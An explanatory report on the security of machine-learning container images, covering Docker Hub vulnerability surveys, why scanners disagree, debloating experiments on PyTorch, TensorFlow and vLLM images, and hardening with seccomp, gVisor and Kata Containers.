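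Downloads, or pulls, are extremely concentrated on Docker Hub, where 113 repositories account for 60.6% of the 663.8 billion on record. A random sample would consist almost entirely of images that hardly anyone uses. The researchers instead ranked images by an exposure score, which adds to an image's own pulls those of the images that build on it:

E(I) = p(I) + Σ p(D).

Here p is the pull count of the repository that publishes an image, and the sum runs over every image D that builds on I and has I as its owner. The owner of D is the most-pulled image among D and all the images it builds on, so each pull counts toward only one base.

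For example, suppose image A has 100 pulls, image B, built on A, has 40, and image C, built on B, has 10. A owns all three and scores 150, while B scores only its own 40. If B had 200 pulls instead, it would own itself and C and score 210, and A would score 100. Alpine, a very small Linux system, has the highest real score, with 11.8 billion pulls of its own and roughly 71 billion through other images.

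The researchers used six open-source tools to scan the 52,895 images with the highest scores, one per repository, which together account for 84.7% of all pulls. Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner look for vulnerabilities, Syft lists components, Dockle checks settings and TruffleHog looks for secrets.

| Finding | Share of images |
|---|---|
| At least one known vulnerability | 96.3% |
| At least one critical vulnerability | 93.4% |
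| At least one misconfiguration | 98.0% |
| No dedicated user, so the container runs as root | 79.1% |
| Credential in an environment variable or file, according to Dockle | 19.5% |
| At least one possible secret, according to TruffleHog | 76.9% |

An image counts as having a critical vulnerability if any of the three scanners rates one of its flaws as critical, which raises the figure. OSV-Scanner rated almost 10% of its findings as critical, and Trivy about 3%. *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (Davison, 2026) reports a lower share from a smaller survey, in which the security company Kaspersky scanned 100 random images with its own product and found critical flaws in 64. The two surveys used different samples and tools, so the true share is uncertain, but it is clearly more than half.

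Popular images were no safer than others, as the correlation between pulls and number of vulnerabilities was practically zero (−0.01). The time since an image's last update made a bigger difference, with a median of 414 vulnerability findings for images updated within the past year and 1,085 for older ones.

Flaws in base images spread widely. Kapelinski and colleagues traced one flaw in zlib, a compression library, to more than 1.1 million images that inherit it from the layers beneath. In an earlier study, *Well Begun is Half Done*, Haque and Babar (2021) built a sample application from Docker's documentation and found 69 vulnerabilities in it, 65 of them from the base image.

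The 98.0% misconfiguration figure makes the images look riskier than they are. The most common warning is that content trust, Docker's older system for checking signatures on download, is off. Content trust is set on the machine that downloads the image, not in the image itself, and Dockle raised this warning for nearly every image it could scan. The share of images that run as root, 79.1%, is a better measure of risk because root access makes a later container escape easier.

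Nearly all the secret hits were false alarms. The researchers classified a random sample of 1,100 of TruffleHog's 4.9 million hits by hand. Only three looked like real credentials, and the other 99.7% were package checksums, test keys, documentation examples and similar strings. A rule that blocks an image for any such hit would therefore stop three-quarters of these images for almost no benefit. But at three in 1,100, the survey would still contain about 13,000 real credentials, with a range of 5,000 to 40,000 because the sample is small. The researchers also rated 2,209 hits "critical", a rating reserved for credentials that TruffleHog had verified as live. A sensible rule would block images with critical hits and send the remaining hits to a filter.

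### Why scanners disagree

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two scanners with the Jaccard index. For scanners that report the sets of findings A and B, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of findings that both report divided by the number that at least one reports. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's registry of hardened images, scans its images with two commercial products, Anchore and Twistlock. One of its automated notices, *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, lists 33 new findings for an image with PyTorch 2.6.0, 22 from Anchore and 11 from Twistlock. Both scanners report the same ten flaws in binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, but Anchore lists each one twice because the image holds binutils as two packages. Each scanner also reports a flaw in pip, Python's package installer.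 Twistlock gives it a CVE number and Anchore an identifier from GitHub, though it is almost certainly the same flaw. Anchore alone reports a flaw in Python itself. The overlap depends on how one counts:

| What counts as one finding | Shared | Total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw identifier in a particular package | 10 | 23 | 0.43 |
| A flaw identifier in any package | 10 | 13 | 0.77 |
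| A flaw, after matching the two names for the pip flaw | 11 | 12 | 0.92 |

The two scanners really disagree about one flaw, but a mechanical comparison puts the overlap at less than half.

ChimangoScan counted findings by flaw and package. Of 80.7 million distinct findings, 66.8% were each reported by only one of the three vulnerability scanners, and 2.7% were reported by all three. The scanner with the most findings reported 66.9% of the total.

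The 2.7% figure probably overstates how much the scanners disagree. Trivy failed on a fifth of the images, mostly because parallel copies of it competed for the same cache, so no flaw in those images could be reported by all three scanners. Leaving out the failed images would raise the figure only to about 3.4%, if they were typical. Differences in how the scanners identify flaws probably matter more. The study describes no step for matching different identifiers of the same flaw, and more than four-fifths of all the agreement it found was between Grype and Trivy. The third scanner, OSV-Scanner, often uses other identifiers. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, a smaller study by Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), only 52% of OSV-Scanner's findings had CVE numbers, compared with at least 93% for each of the other six tools.

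That study ran seven tools on 48 images. The tools' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 findings, and no finding appeared in all seven lists. Grype and Trivy had the highest overlap, at 0.69, and no other pair was above 0.38. Across pairs of tools, the correlation between shared databases and shared findings was 0.88. Scanners that use the same sources report similar findings, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that both are right.

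Kaur, Dugré and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis*, looked more closely at why scanners' results differ. They scanned neuroscience images using copies of the vulnerability databases from the same date, so timing could not explain the differences. Anchore reported 4,453 vulnerabilities that the other scanners did not, all but ten of them in a single package of header files for compiling C programs. The other scanners ignored that package wholly or in part. Other differences came from bugs in Anchore and from Clair's use of the wrong database entry for an old version of Ubuntu.

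| Study | What the tools scanned | Vulnerability scanners compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | Docker images from a set of 44 | 3 | Jaccard index 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Churakova and colleagues | 48 Docker Hub images | 7 | Best pair 0.69, several pairs near 0 |
| Kapelinski and colleagues | 52,895 Docker Hub images | 3 | 2.7% of findings common to all three |
| Zhou and colleagues | Open-source code repositories | 2 | Nearly complete |

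Zhou and colleagues got a very different result with the same two tools, Grype and Trivy. Working from lock files, which record the exact version of every library a package manager installed, they found that Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities and Trivy 5,555 across hundreds of projects. Churakova and colleagues concluded that SBOM quality does not explain the disagreement, because overlap stayed low even when different tools read the same SBOM. The two results are compatible if the disagreement comes from operating-system packages, which fill most container images but do not appear in lock files. Distributions rename packages, split them and patch old versions, and each tool handles these changes differently. In Churakova and colleagues' tests, Trivy's direct scan of the images had an overlap of only 0.55 with its scan of the SBOMs it had made from them.

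Churakova et al. and Kapelinski et al. both recommend using at least two scanners with different databases. A second scanner will catch some real flaws that the first one misses, but it will also add false alarms and duplicates, so a team needs to match identifiers before comparing or counting findings. Each scanner is also another program with access to the build, and attackers have already compromised the scanner Trivy.

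### What size and churn mean for machine-learning images

Machine-learning images are larger than most container images and change more often. The 739 images that Jebari and colleagues managed to build had a median size of 5.69 GB and an average of 10.27 GB, which was raised by a few very large images. The median was 17.25 GB for training images and 1.72 GB for serving images.

According to *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems*, OSV-Scanner cannot scan large containers and Trivy slows down on them. A failed scan must therefore block the image, because an empty report could otherwise be mistaken for a clean one. But image size is a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities a scanner will find. Kaur and colleagues found that the number of vulnerabilities rises by about 1.7 with each package. A hundred small utilities may therefore add far more vulnerabilities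 than a few CUDA libraries that take up several gigabytes.

Frequent rebuilds matter more, because even a small change can make an old scan result out of date. The 44.4% of training and inference commits that call for a new image amount to about 500 rebuilds per Dockerfile over its history. In 96.4% of these cases, only files copied into the image, such as code or settings, had changed, not the Dockerfile itself. But Docker reruns every build step after the first one that changed, and a typical rebuild repeats about 70% of the work. If that includes installing packages without fixed versions, the new image may contain different libraries.

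ChimangoScan's six tools together took a median of 117 seconds per image, so 500 scans would take about 16 hours of machine time, though large training images would take longer. Computers can easily handle that, but people can't read hundreds of findings from each scan. The practical solution is to pin package versions with a lock file, scan every build automatically and show people only the findings that have changed since the previous build.

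### Scans of current PyTorch, CUDA and vLLM images

Even images from vendors that specialize in clean images contain known vulnerabilities. Chainguard, which sells images with few packages and frequent updates, lists six vulnerabilities for a current version of its vLLM image, *vllm-openai*. One is rated high and none critical, and the image's copy of Python dates from October 30, 2026. The list for Chainguard's *tritonserver-vllm-backend*, which combines vLLM with NVIDIA's Triton server, includes three critical vulnerabilities, one in Perl and two in Python. Six vulnerabilities is far fewer than the hundreds typical of images on Docker Hub, which suggests that many of the usual ones are avoidable.

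Duplicates can distort even short lists of vulnerabilities. The page for Chainguard's *lmcache-vllm-openai* lists one flaw in glibc, the standard C library, five times because the library comes in five packages.

Iron Bank's notice about PyTorch 2.6.0 also counts some flaws more than once. Its 33 findings come down to about a dozen flaws, none rated above medium. The notice gives their scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw, and all are 0.02% or less. It also lists none of them as being in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A second notice, *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, reports 12 new findings for a CUDA version of the image, including a flaw with a CVE number from 2023.

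On February 27, 2026, Red Hat issued critical advisories for both the AMD and NVIDIA versions of its AI Inference Server image. The AMD advisory, *RHSA-2026:3462* (2026), concerns Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning work over many computers. Anyone who can reach Ray's interface for submitting jobs can use it to run their own code without logging in.

### Presence and exploitability

A scanner shows that a flawed version of a package is present. Whether an attacker can exploit the flaw depends on what the container runs, how the team has configured it and who can reach it.

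Grype and Trivy reported 113 vulnerabilities in a set of small open-source projects written in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby. Zhou and colleagues manually checked the code and found that only nine applied to the projects. The other 92% were false alarms by that standard, although the scanners had usually identified the package and version correctly. In one Ruby project, ten of the reported flaws were in parts of a large library that the project never loaded. Analyzing which functions the code calls cut the 113 reports to 42 without losing any of the nine real ones.

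The 92% figure may not hold for a serving container, because the sample was small and consisted of code projects rather than whole images. The analysis also excluded dynamically loaded code, which is common in Python machine-learning libraries. Even a flaw in a program that the server never uses may help an attacker who has already broken in another way. Removing the unused package deals with both the false alarm and this risk.

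Severity ratings are a poor substitute for analyzing how a flaw can be exploited. Haque and Babar give the example of a flaw rated "high" that an attacker can use only from the local network, with administrator access and some help from a user. They also found that highly exploitable flaws were more common in minimal base images, so an image with fewer reported flaws is not always safer.

The opposite danger is that a team that fixes only the flaws on CISA's list may miss one that attackers are trying to exploit, as the case of Ray shows. Red Hat's description fits CVE-2023-48022, a flaw that Ray's developers have disputed on the grounds that nobody should expose Ray to an open network. That argument may hold on a well-isolated cluster. But according to GCVE's *CVE-2023-48022*, decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit the flaw as recently as October 27, 2026, and it was still missing from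 CISA's list.

A reasonable order is therefore to fix reachable flaws that attackers are already using, then other reachable flaws by severity, and to leave the rest for the next routine update. A "not affected" judgement should be reviewed whenever the container's job changes. If the letter-sorting team starts accepting scanned letters and switches to a vision model, its VEX statement about vLLM may no longer be true.

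### Expiry, pinning and patching

A scan result reflects what the vulnerability databases contained on the day of the scan. In 2025, for example, a team could have scanned an image containing PyTorch 2.6, found nothing serious and relied on PyTorch's safeguard against malicious pickle files when loading weights. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* now describes a flaw in that safeguard, in every PyTorch version before 2.10.0, that lets a malicious weights file corrupt memory and possibly run code. Only a new scan of the unchanged image would reveal the flaw.

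For this reason, NVIDIA keeps scanning the images in its catalog after it publishes them. A team should do the same for every image it is running, because the admission check happens only once. Rescanning takes little work, since a scanner can compare a stored SBOM with the current vulnerability database without downloading the image.

Pinning a digest makes the problem worse because it keeps out the fixes that a moving tag would have brought in, although it also prevents an attacker from swapping the image. Kaur and colleagues note that scientists avoid updates because a new library version can slightly change their numerical results, and the same worry applies to training runs. Yet updating the operating-system packages removed about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in their images and broke none of the analyses they tested, though they did not check for small numerical changes.

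It is better to apply security updates by building a new image, testing and scanning it, and pinning the new digest. Kaur and colleagues instead suggest installing updates each time a container starts. The container would then run code that its digest does not cover and that nobody has checked, which would defeat the purpose of a validated image.

It is harder to decide how soon to update a pinned version. Davison, reporting on the Kaspersky scan, points out that frequent updates increase exposure to supply-chain attacks. A team that had installed the malicious TanStack packages within minutes of their release would have been among the first victims. Waiting a few days before taking routine updates gives others time to notice such an attack, but urgent fixes for reachable flaws should not wait. As a compromise, NVIDIA offers production branches, which keep a program's interfaces stable for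 nine months and add monthly patches for high and critical flaws.

AI probably makes long delays riskier. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and AI models can now do much of the work of turning it into an attack. None of the scanning studies measured the time from disclosure to exploitation, so they cannot show how much AI has shortened it. The Ray record covers only attempts since April 2024, months after the flaw became public. If attackers now exploit some flaws within days of disclosure, the letter-sorting team's weekly scan limit is too loose for a server that strangers can reach. Scanning the stored SBOM daily would require almost no extra resources.

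## Experiments in removing unused software from machine-learning images

A team can also shorten the list of vulnerabilities a scanner reports by deleting software that the container never uses. Researchers call such software bloat and its removal debloating. In experiments on machine-learning images, debloating removed most of the reported vulnerabilities but a much smaller share of the critical ones. In one trial, two of the debloating tools broke most of the images. Two machine-learning images debloated with a better tool failed at five of eight new jobs.

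### The Chalmers study

*Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad measurement of unused software in machine-learning containers. The researchers used eight public images from TensorFlow, PyTorch and NVIDIA to set up 15 containers, each with one job, such as training an image classifier or serving a language model.

They ran each job and recorded the container's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file. A modified version of a tool called Cimplifier then kept every file the job had touched and deleted the rest. Let F be the set of files in the original image and F′ the set that the container needs to do its job correctly. The bloat is then

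B = F − F′,

and for an image that shrinks from size s to size s′, the bloat degree is

d = (s − s′) / s.

Whether a file is bloat therefore depends on what the container is used for. A file used only for training is bloat in a serving container, even if the framework cannot train without it.

One of the 15 containers served ResNet, an image classifier, with TensorFlow's serving software. Its container image shrank from 8.43 GB to 3.92 GB, so d = (8.43 − 3.92) / 8.43, or about 0.53. The scanner Grype reported 887 vulnerabilities in the original, of which eight remained, one of medium severity and seven of low severity. The smaller container classified pictures as accurately and quickly as the original.

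Across all 15 containers, unused files accounted for 36% to 80% of the image's size and 66% to 99% of the reported vulnerabilities. The table shows seven of the containers.

| Image and job | Size removed | All vulnerabilities | Critical vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Serving, serving ResNet | 53% | 887 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| TensorFlow Serving, serving the language model BERT | 73% | 887 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
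| TensorFlow, training ResNet | 39% | 1,612 → 425 | 13 → 12 |
| TensorFlow, tuning BERT | 65% | 1,612 → 425 | 13 → 12 |
| PyTorch, tuning BERT | 80% | 390 → 20 | 4 → 3 |
| NVIDIA's PyTorch image, tuning BERT | 78% | 1,836 → 346 | 66 → 54 |
| NVIDIA's TensorFlow image, tuning BERT | 76% | 2,611 → 897 | 41 → 27 |

Several of these images dated from 2020, so their age probably accounts for part of their long lists of vulnerabilities. Kaur and colleagues removed about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in their own images just by updating packages. That reduction is close to the lower end of the Chalmers results, and updating packages is much less likely to break anything than removing software.

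Zhang and colleagues could not rely on an ordinary scan of the smaller images. Scanners read the package manager's records, which Cimplifier deletes because a running job never opens them. A scan might then find almost nothing, whatever the image still contains. The researchers instead took each vulnerability from the original scan and checked whether the files linked to it were still there. A team that debloats its images needs to do something similar, or at least keep the SBOM from before the removal. Otherwise, its admission policy may accept an image because the scanner can no longer identify its contents.

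### Large libraries and small vulnerable packages

The amount of software removed was a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities removed. Four of the containers used the same TensorFlow image for different jobs. They shrank by between 36% and 65%, yet each went from 1,612 vulnerabilities to 425.

Most of the containers' size and most of their reported vulnerabilities came from different packages. Machine-learning packages made up 53% to 97% of each container's size, and the 30 packages with the most unused data were all machine-learning packages, 27 of them for GPUs. NVIDIA's cuDNN library, for example, takes up about 1.55 GB, but in several containers the job mostly used a single 155 KB file that passes requests to the rest of the library. Scanners reported few flaws in most of these packages. Most reported flaws were in small generic packages, such as encryption libraries and command-line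 tools, which the jobs hardly used.

In the ResNet serving container, one generic package of about 5 MB, linux-libc-dev, accounted for 462 of the 887 vulnerabilities. It contains header files for compiling C programs against the Linux kernel. Scanners attribute the kernel's vulnerabilities to it, but a container runs on the host's kernel, so deleting the headers fixes none of them. Excluding this package, removing unused software still reduced the count from 425 to 8.

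Machine-learning packages may not actually be safer. Zhang and colleagues note that security researchers may simply have examined them less. Their count also varies greatly by framework, with 218 known flaws in one version of TensorFlow and one in a version of PyTorch. The PyTorch and vLLM flaws published in 2026 suggest that closer scrutiny finds more.

Across the 15 containers, debloating reduced the total number of reported vulnerabilities by 76%, but the number of critical ones by only 21%, from 250 to 197. *BLAFS* (Zhang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) describes later tests with a different tool, in which two NVIDIA images for recommendation systems lost more than three-quarters of their vulnerabilities but only one critical vulnerability each (47 to 46 and 15 to 14). Because debloating removes files that the job doesn't open, the vulnerabilities that remain are in files that it does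 open, and these are also the ones an attacker is most likely to be able to reach.

### Unused code inside GPU libraries

Tools that delete whole files must keep a library of several hundred megabytes even if the job uses only one function in it. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, looked inside these libraries, including NVIDIA's closed-source ones.

A program running on the CPU has to look up a GPU function by name before launching it for the first time. The tool Negativa-ML intercepts that lookup and records the name. It then searches the library's blocks of compiled GPU code and keeps only those that contain a recorded function and were built for the GPU model in use. It removes the rest, along with unused CPU functions. A GPU function can launch others without the CPU's involvement, but the compiler puts such functions in the same block, so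 keeping whole blocks preserves them.

The researchers tested the tool on ten workloads that used PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. It removed 66% to 75% of the GPU code and 46% to 72% of the CPU code, and the workloads still gave essentially the same results. For vLLM serving the language model Llama 2, it cut the size of the libraries by 48%, from an original 3.9 GB.

Over 80% of the removed GPU blocks had been built for other GPU models. One PyTorch library contained code for six GPU architectures, though a given machine needs code for only one. Removing the other five saves disk space and loading time but probably does little for security, because a GPU can't load code built for a different architecture. The study measured size, memory and speed, but did not count vulnerabilities.

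A trimmed library may also work only for the model it was trimmed for. Zhang and Ali-Eldin suggest that code one workload leaves unused is probably unnecessary for others. Their figures support this for CPU functions, where the overlap between PyTorch workloads, measured by the Jaccard index, was at least 0.73. For GPU functions it was never above 0.42 and often below 0.1. A team that switched to a different kind of model would therefore have to trace and trim its libraries again.

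### How debloating breaks containers

In the 2022 Chalmers tests, the popular debloating tool DockerSlim (now SlimToolKit) broke the containers by removing GPU libraries they needed. The *BLAFS* paper gives a likely reason. SlimToolKit and Cimplifier begin tracing only after the container has started, so they miss files read during startup, which can include CUDA libraries. In a trial on 22 images, Cimplifier produced a working container for only seven and SlimToolKit for eight.

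BLAFS avoids this problem by working inside the container's file system. It adds an empty layer on top of the image and moves each file into that layer when the container first reads it. At the end, BLAFS deletes the unused files left in the old layers. This method worked for all 22 images, including two large Amazon training images that shrank by more than 80%.

However, "worked" here means that the container could repeat the jobs it had performed during tracing. To test new jobs, the researchers traced the two Amazon images while training one type of neural network, then ran four other machine-learning jobs on each. Three of the four failed on the PyTorch image and two on the TensorFlow image, because files were missing.

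Ordinary server images are less likely to break when tracing covers only some of their jobs. *The Cure is in the Cause* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, traced 20 popular images running only their most basic job. After the unused software was removed, 18 of them could still do every task on the researchers' list. Machine-learning frameworks probably do worse because different jobs use different Python packages and GPU libraries.

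The researchers tried two remedies. The first keeps all of any Python package that the traced job accessed, along with the packages it depends on. With this change, all eight of the new jobs succeeded. The two images were 64% and 54% larger than their smallest versions, but would still be less than a third of their original size. The second remedy fetches a missing file from a remote store when the container needs it. This prevents crashes, but it brings back vulnerable code whenever someone triggers a request for it, so BLAFS turns it off in its security mode.

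Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *An Effective Docker Image Slimming Approach* that tracing can easily miss commands a program needs. In their example, a small server runs a system command to list files when a client connects. If no client connects while SlimToolKit is tracing the server, the tool doesn't detect the command and deletes it. Their alternative finds such commands by analysing the source code, without running the program. It made images up to 61.4% smaller, but it works only for projects written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers.

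Better test cases would help with missed commands but are unlikely to solve the whole problem. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight tools that remove code from within programs. For comparison, two researchers independently cut each of 11 C programs down to one chosen function by hand, keeping the error handling, and agreed almost completely on what to keep. Tools that relied on test runs deleted up to 94% of the lines that should have stayed. Three tools that mainly analyzed the code without running it deleted almost nothing important, but on average kept 66% to 85% of the functions that should have been removed.

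The deleted code often handled errors. One tool removed the code that reports a failure when the system cannot create a directory. That code runs only when the disk fails or fills up, so ordinary inputs don't trigger it. Debloating can also create new flaws. One tool removed a check from a program that deletes files, and when the tool tested the result, the program deleted a system directory in the tool's own container. These experiments were on command-line programs. Removing entire files from an image is less likely to break a program's logic, but a training container may also need a removed file for the first time days into a run, for example when a disk fills up.

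*A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) found the same trade-off between safety and removing all unused code in 59 small tests of three tools. The most cautious tool left unused code behind for every language feature tested. It was unsafe only with code that a program chooses and loads while running, which is also common in Python machine-learning libraries.

Tracing can add private data to an image. Zhang and colleagues found that SlimToolKit saves changes made during the trace, so a database image kept the records the test had inserted. If the letter-sorting team traced its server with real letters and the server wrote any of them to disk, customers' text could end up in the registry.

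### Images built small from the start

The alternative is to leave unneeded software out when building the image. Google's "distroless" images contain the libraries that a program needs to run but no shell or package manager. Chainguard and Docker offer catalogs of similar hardened images. Red Hat's smallest base image has no package manager, and NVIDIA removes unused packages before it publishes an image. A team can do much of this itself with a multi-stage build, which compiles the software in one image and copies only the results into another. A multi-stage build would probably have kept linux-libc-dev out of the ResNet container without any tracing.

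A minimal image is usually easier to validate than a debloated one. The builder can keep the package records that scanners use, and the supplier's signature covers the exact files that the supplier tested. Debloating a signed image produces a new digest that the supplier's signature doesn't cover, so the team has to test, scan and sign the result itself.

A minimal base image does not make PyTorch or cuDNN smaller, and the base is usually only a small part of the finished image. Some jobs also need tools that a minimal image leaves out. For example, PyTorch can speed up a model by compiling it at run time, which may require a C compiler. One of the jobs that failed on the debloated PyTorch image used this feature.

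Chainguard and Docker advertise zero or almost zero known CVEs for their hardened images. These are the vendors' own figures, and they depend on the scanner, the date and which findings the vendor has marked "not affected". Chainguard's pages still listed known vulnerabilities in its vLLM images, some of them critical. Independent tests of such claims are hard to find, but a buyer can run a simple one by running two scanners on the image, each with and without the vendor's VEX statements.

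Haque and Babar's results for minimal base images suggest that even an accurate low count may be misleading, although their study predates most of today's hardened catalogs.

### From fewer CVEs to fewer successful attacks

The studies of machine-learning images counted known vulnerabilities, which is much easier than measuring how many attacks still work. None of them attacked an image before and after debloating. A 76% drop in vulnerabilities would mean 76% fewer successful attacks only if every flaw were equally likely to be exploited. That is especially doubtful here, because debloating removes flaws only in files that normal operation doesn't use.

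Unused code still carries some risk. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, was in an optional feature of the OpenSSL encryption library that few users needed. Any attacker could use the feature by sending a request for it. Removing it would have stopped the attack, but a tool that keeps or deletes whole files would have left the feature in place because the server needed the rest of the library.

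The most direct test is in *MERGESHUFFLE* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026), which presents a tool that rebuilds libraries with only the code a program uses. Zhang and Ali-Eldin installed a version of the XZ compression library with a hidden back door, discovered in 2024, that let its attacker in through a server's remote-login program. They traced a normal login and rebuilt the library from the trace. Normal logins still worked afterwards, but logins through the back door failed.

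This is good evidence that removing code can stop a real attack, but it comes from a single case, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The method worked because nobody used the back door during the trace. If malicious code runs every time a program starts, as a password-stealing Python package might, a tracing tool will classify it as necessary and keep it.

Removing shells and download tools may also slow an attacker who has already broken in. The benefit is probably smaller for machine-learning containers than for others, because most machine-learning containers include Python, which can open files, make network connections and start programs without a shell. Restricting the container's system calls would also limit an attacker who uses Python. Debloating the image doesn't change the host's kernel, GPU driver or NVIDIA Container Toolkit, so an attacker could still use any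 flaws there to escape the container.

A better experiment would collect working attacks on a set of serving images and run each one against the original, updated, debloated and minimal versions of the image. Until someone does this, the letter-sorting team would do best to build a small serving image, keep it updated and use tracing only to suggest what else to leave out. An engineer can then remove whole packages from the build recipe and run the full set of tests, including tests with a full disk and a lost network connection.

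## How a hardened environment confines training and serving

Slimming an image leaves the host's kernel and GPU driver unchanged, and some malicious code will get past any check. A hardened environment is a host, runtime and network configured to give a container only the access its task needs, which limits the harm an attacker can do by running code inside it. Most of these limits add little overhead and are practical for both training and serving. The GPU driver is harder to protect because every GPU program has to communicate with it. Credentials need separate protection because someone who logs in to the training platform with a stolen password may not need to attack a container.

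### Restrictions on an ordinary container

**User account.** Most popular Docker Hub images run as root unless the operator chooses another account. Root inside a container normally has the same user ID as root on the host, so an attacker who escapes, for example through a mistakenly shared host directory, has administrator rights on the host. Running the container as an ordinary user limits an attacker to that user's permissions, although a kernel flaw may still let them gain more.

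**Capabilities.** Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, such as mounting file systems or changing network settings, and container runtimes grant some of them by default. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for securing containerized AI applications* recommends dropping them all and adding back only those the program needs. Privileged mode instead gives a container nearly all of the host's powers and devices, which undoes most other restrictions. Giving a container access to the runtime's control socket is about as dangerous, because code in the container can then start new containers with any settings.

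A read-only file system prevents an attacker from replacing the server's code or leaving behind a program that survives a restart. The container still needs a few writable directories for temporary files. The restriction does little to stop an attacker from running code only in memory, which is easy in Python.

**Outbound network.** Kubernetes lets any container connect to any other, and usually to the internet, until someone sets a network policy. A policy that denies everything except a short list of addresses makes it harder for an attacker to download tools, send out stolen weights or reach other services in the cluster. It also hinders cryptocurrency mining, which Alibaba Cloud describes as hard to notice on training machines because their GPUs are already busy. The policy has no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't support it. If the list permits a cloud provider's whole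 storage service, an attacker can send data to their own account there, so it should permit only the team's own storage.

**Credentials.** By default, Kubernetes places a service-account token in each container, which programs there can use to authenticate to the cluster's API. If the token has wide permissions, anyone who reads it can take over the cluster. Few training scripts or model servers need this token, and the operator can turn the default off. For storage, temporary credentials with narrow permissions are safer than permanent keys. A short lifetime limits the damage from a credential that leaks into a log, but an attacker who stays in the container can read each replacement.

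**Namespaces and nodes.** A Kubernetes namespace is a section of the cluster with its own permissions, secrets and network rules. It is unrelated to the kernel namespaces that isolate processes, and containers in two Kubernetes namespaces may run on the same machine and kernel. If machines (nodes) are reserved for one team or one level of trust, an escape from a container exposes only containers from the same team or trust level. However, the reserved GPUs sit idle whenever that group has nothing to run.

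### How much of the kernel a filter closes off

Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, blocks a program's requests to the kernel unless they are on an allowlist. An attacker can usually reach a kernel flaw only through particular system calls, so blocking those calls prevents the attack even on an unpatched kernel.

Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, measured how much protection a tailored system-call filter adds. They analyzed 100 Linux programs and their libraries to list every call each program might make. On average, they could block 247.71 of 335 system calls (74%), while Docker's default filter blocks 49 (15%). In test runs, the programs made only about 14 different calls each, so the researchers added a check inside the kernel that allows a rarely used call only if it comes from an expected place in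 the program. With this check, the system closed off about 71 published kernel flaws per program and slowed the programs by about 1%.

A machine-learning container would probably gain less. The tests covered programs written in C and C++, 80 of them common utilities such as `ls`, whereas a PyTorch server makes more varied demands and loads much of its code while running. A GPU program also needs ioctl, a general-purpose call that passes commands to device drivers. Ioctl had the most known flaws, 29, of any call in the researchers' table of blocked calls. A filter can allow some ioctl commands and block others by number, but it can't inspect the data in memory that a command points to.

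A container can easily end up running without even the default system-call filter. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products for running code written by AI, each with its default settings. One of them, Daytona, ran ordinary containers with no system-call filter. An operator should therefore check the filter on a running container instead of assuming that the runtime applied one.

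### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that implements most of what Linux does. When code in the container makes a system call, gVisor redirects the call to the Sentry, which answers it itself. The Sentry sometimes needs the host's help, but a filter restricts which calls it can make. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that the few remaining calls can reach.

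The Sentry can't replace the GPU driver, because NVIDIA's driver has to control the real card. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component called nvproxy that passes driver commands through:

1. The program in the container opens one of three NVIDIA device files that gVisor exposes and sends an ioctl command.
2. nvproxy looks for the command on a list for the installed driver version. If it isn't there, the command fails.
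3. nvproxy copies the command's data into the Sentry's memory and translates any memory addresses and file references.
4. The Sentry sends the command to the NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel, which carries it out.

If the driver code behind one of the listed commands has a flaw, code inside gVisor can reach it much as code in an ordinary container can. nvproxy does not check whether the memory transfers a program requests are safe, but it blocks commands that no supported workload needs. By default, it allows only computing and basic management, not graphics or video.

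nvproxy has to know the exact layout of each command, and NVIDIA can change the layout in any release. gVisor therefore supports only certain driver versions, and a team may have to wait for a new gVisor release before it can install a driver update. Such a delay is awkward, because prompt driver updates are the main remedy for the flaws that gVisor lets through.

### Kata Containers and micro virtual machines

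Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod (one or more containers that start together) in its own small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. For GPU work, it assigns the whole card to that machine. The Kata Containers project describes these steps:

1. NVIDIA's management software detaches the GPU from the host's usual driver and binds it to VFIO, a Linux mechanism for handing a device to a virtual machine.
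2. When someone requests a GPU container, Kubernetes reserves a card and the Kata runtime looks up which one.
3. The runtime starts a virtual machine with the card already attached.
4. The virtual machine boots its own kernel, and a startup program loads the NVIDIA driver into it.
5. An agent inside the virtual machine starts the container and gives it the GPU's device files and driver libraries.

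The container can still reach the entire NVIDIA driver, but the driver is now the guest's copy. A tool from the NVIDIA Container Toolkit also runs inside the guest. An attacker who exploits either one gains control of the guest's kernel but needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the card itself, to reach the host. The attacker also gains full control of the GPU, so the operator should reset the card before another customer uses it.

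A team that uses Kata has to install a new guest image to get a driver fix, because updating the host's driver does not update the guest's. The team's ordinary image scans won't detect an outdated guest image.

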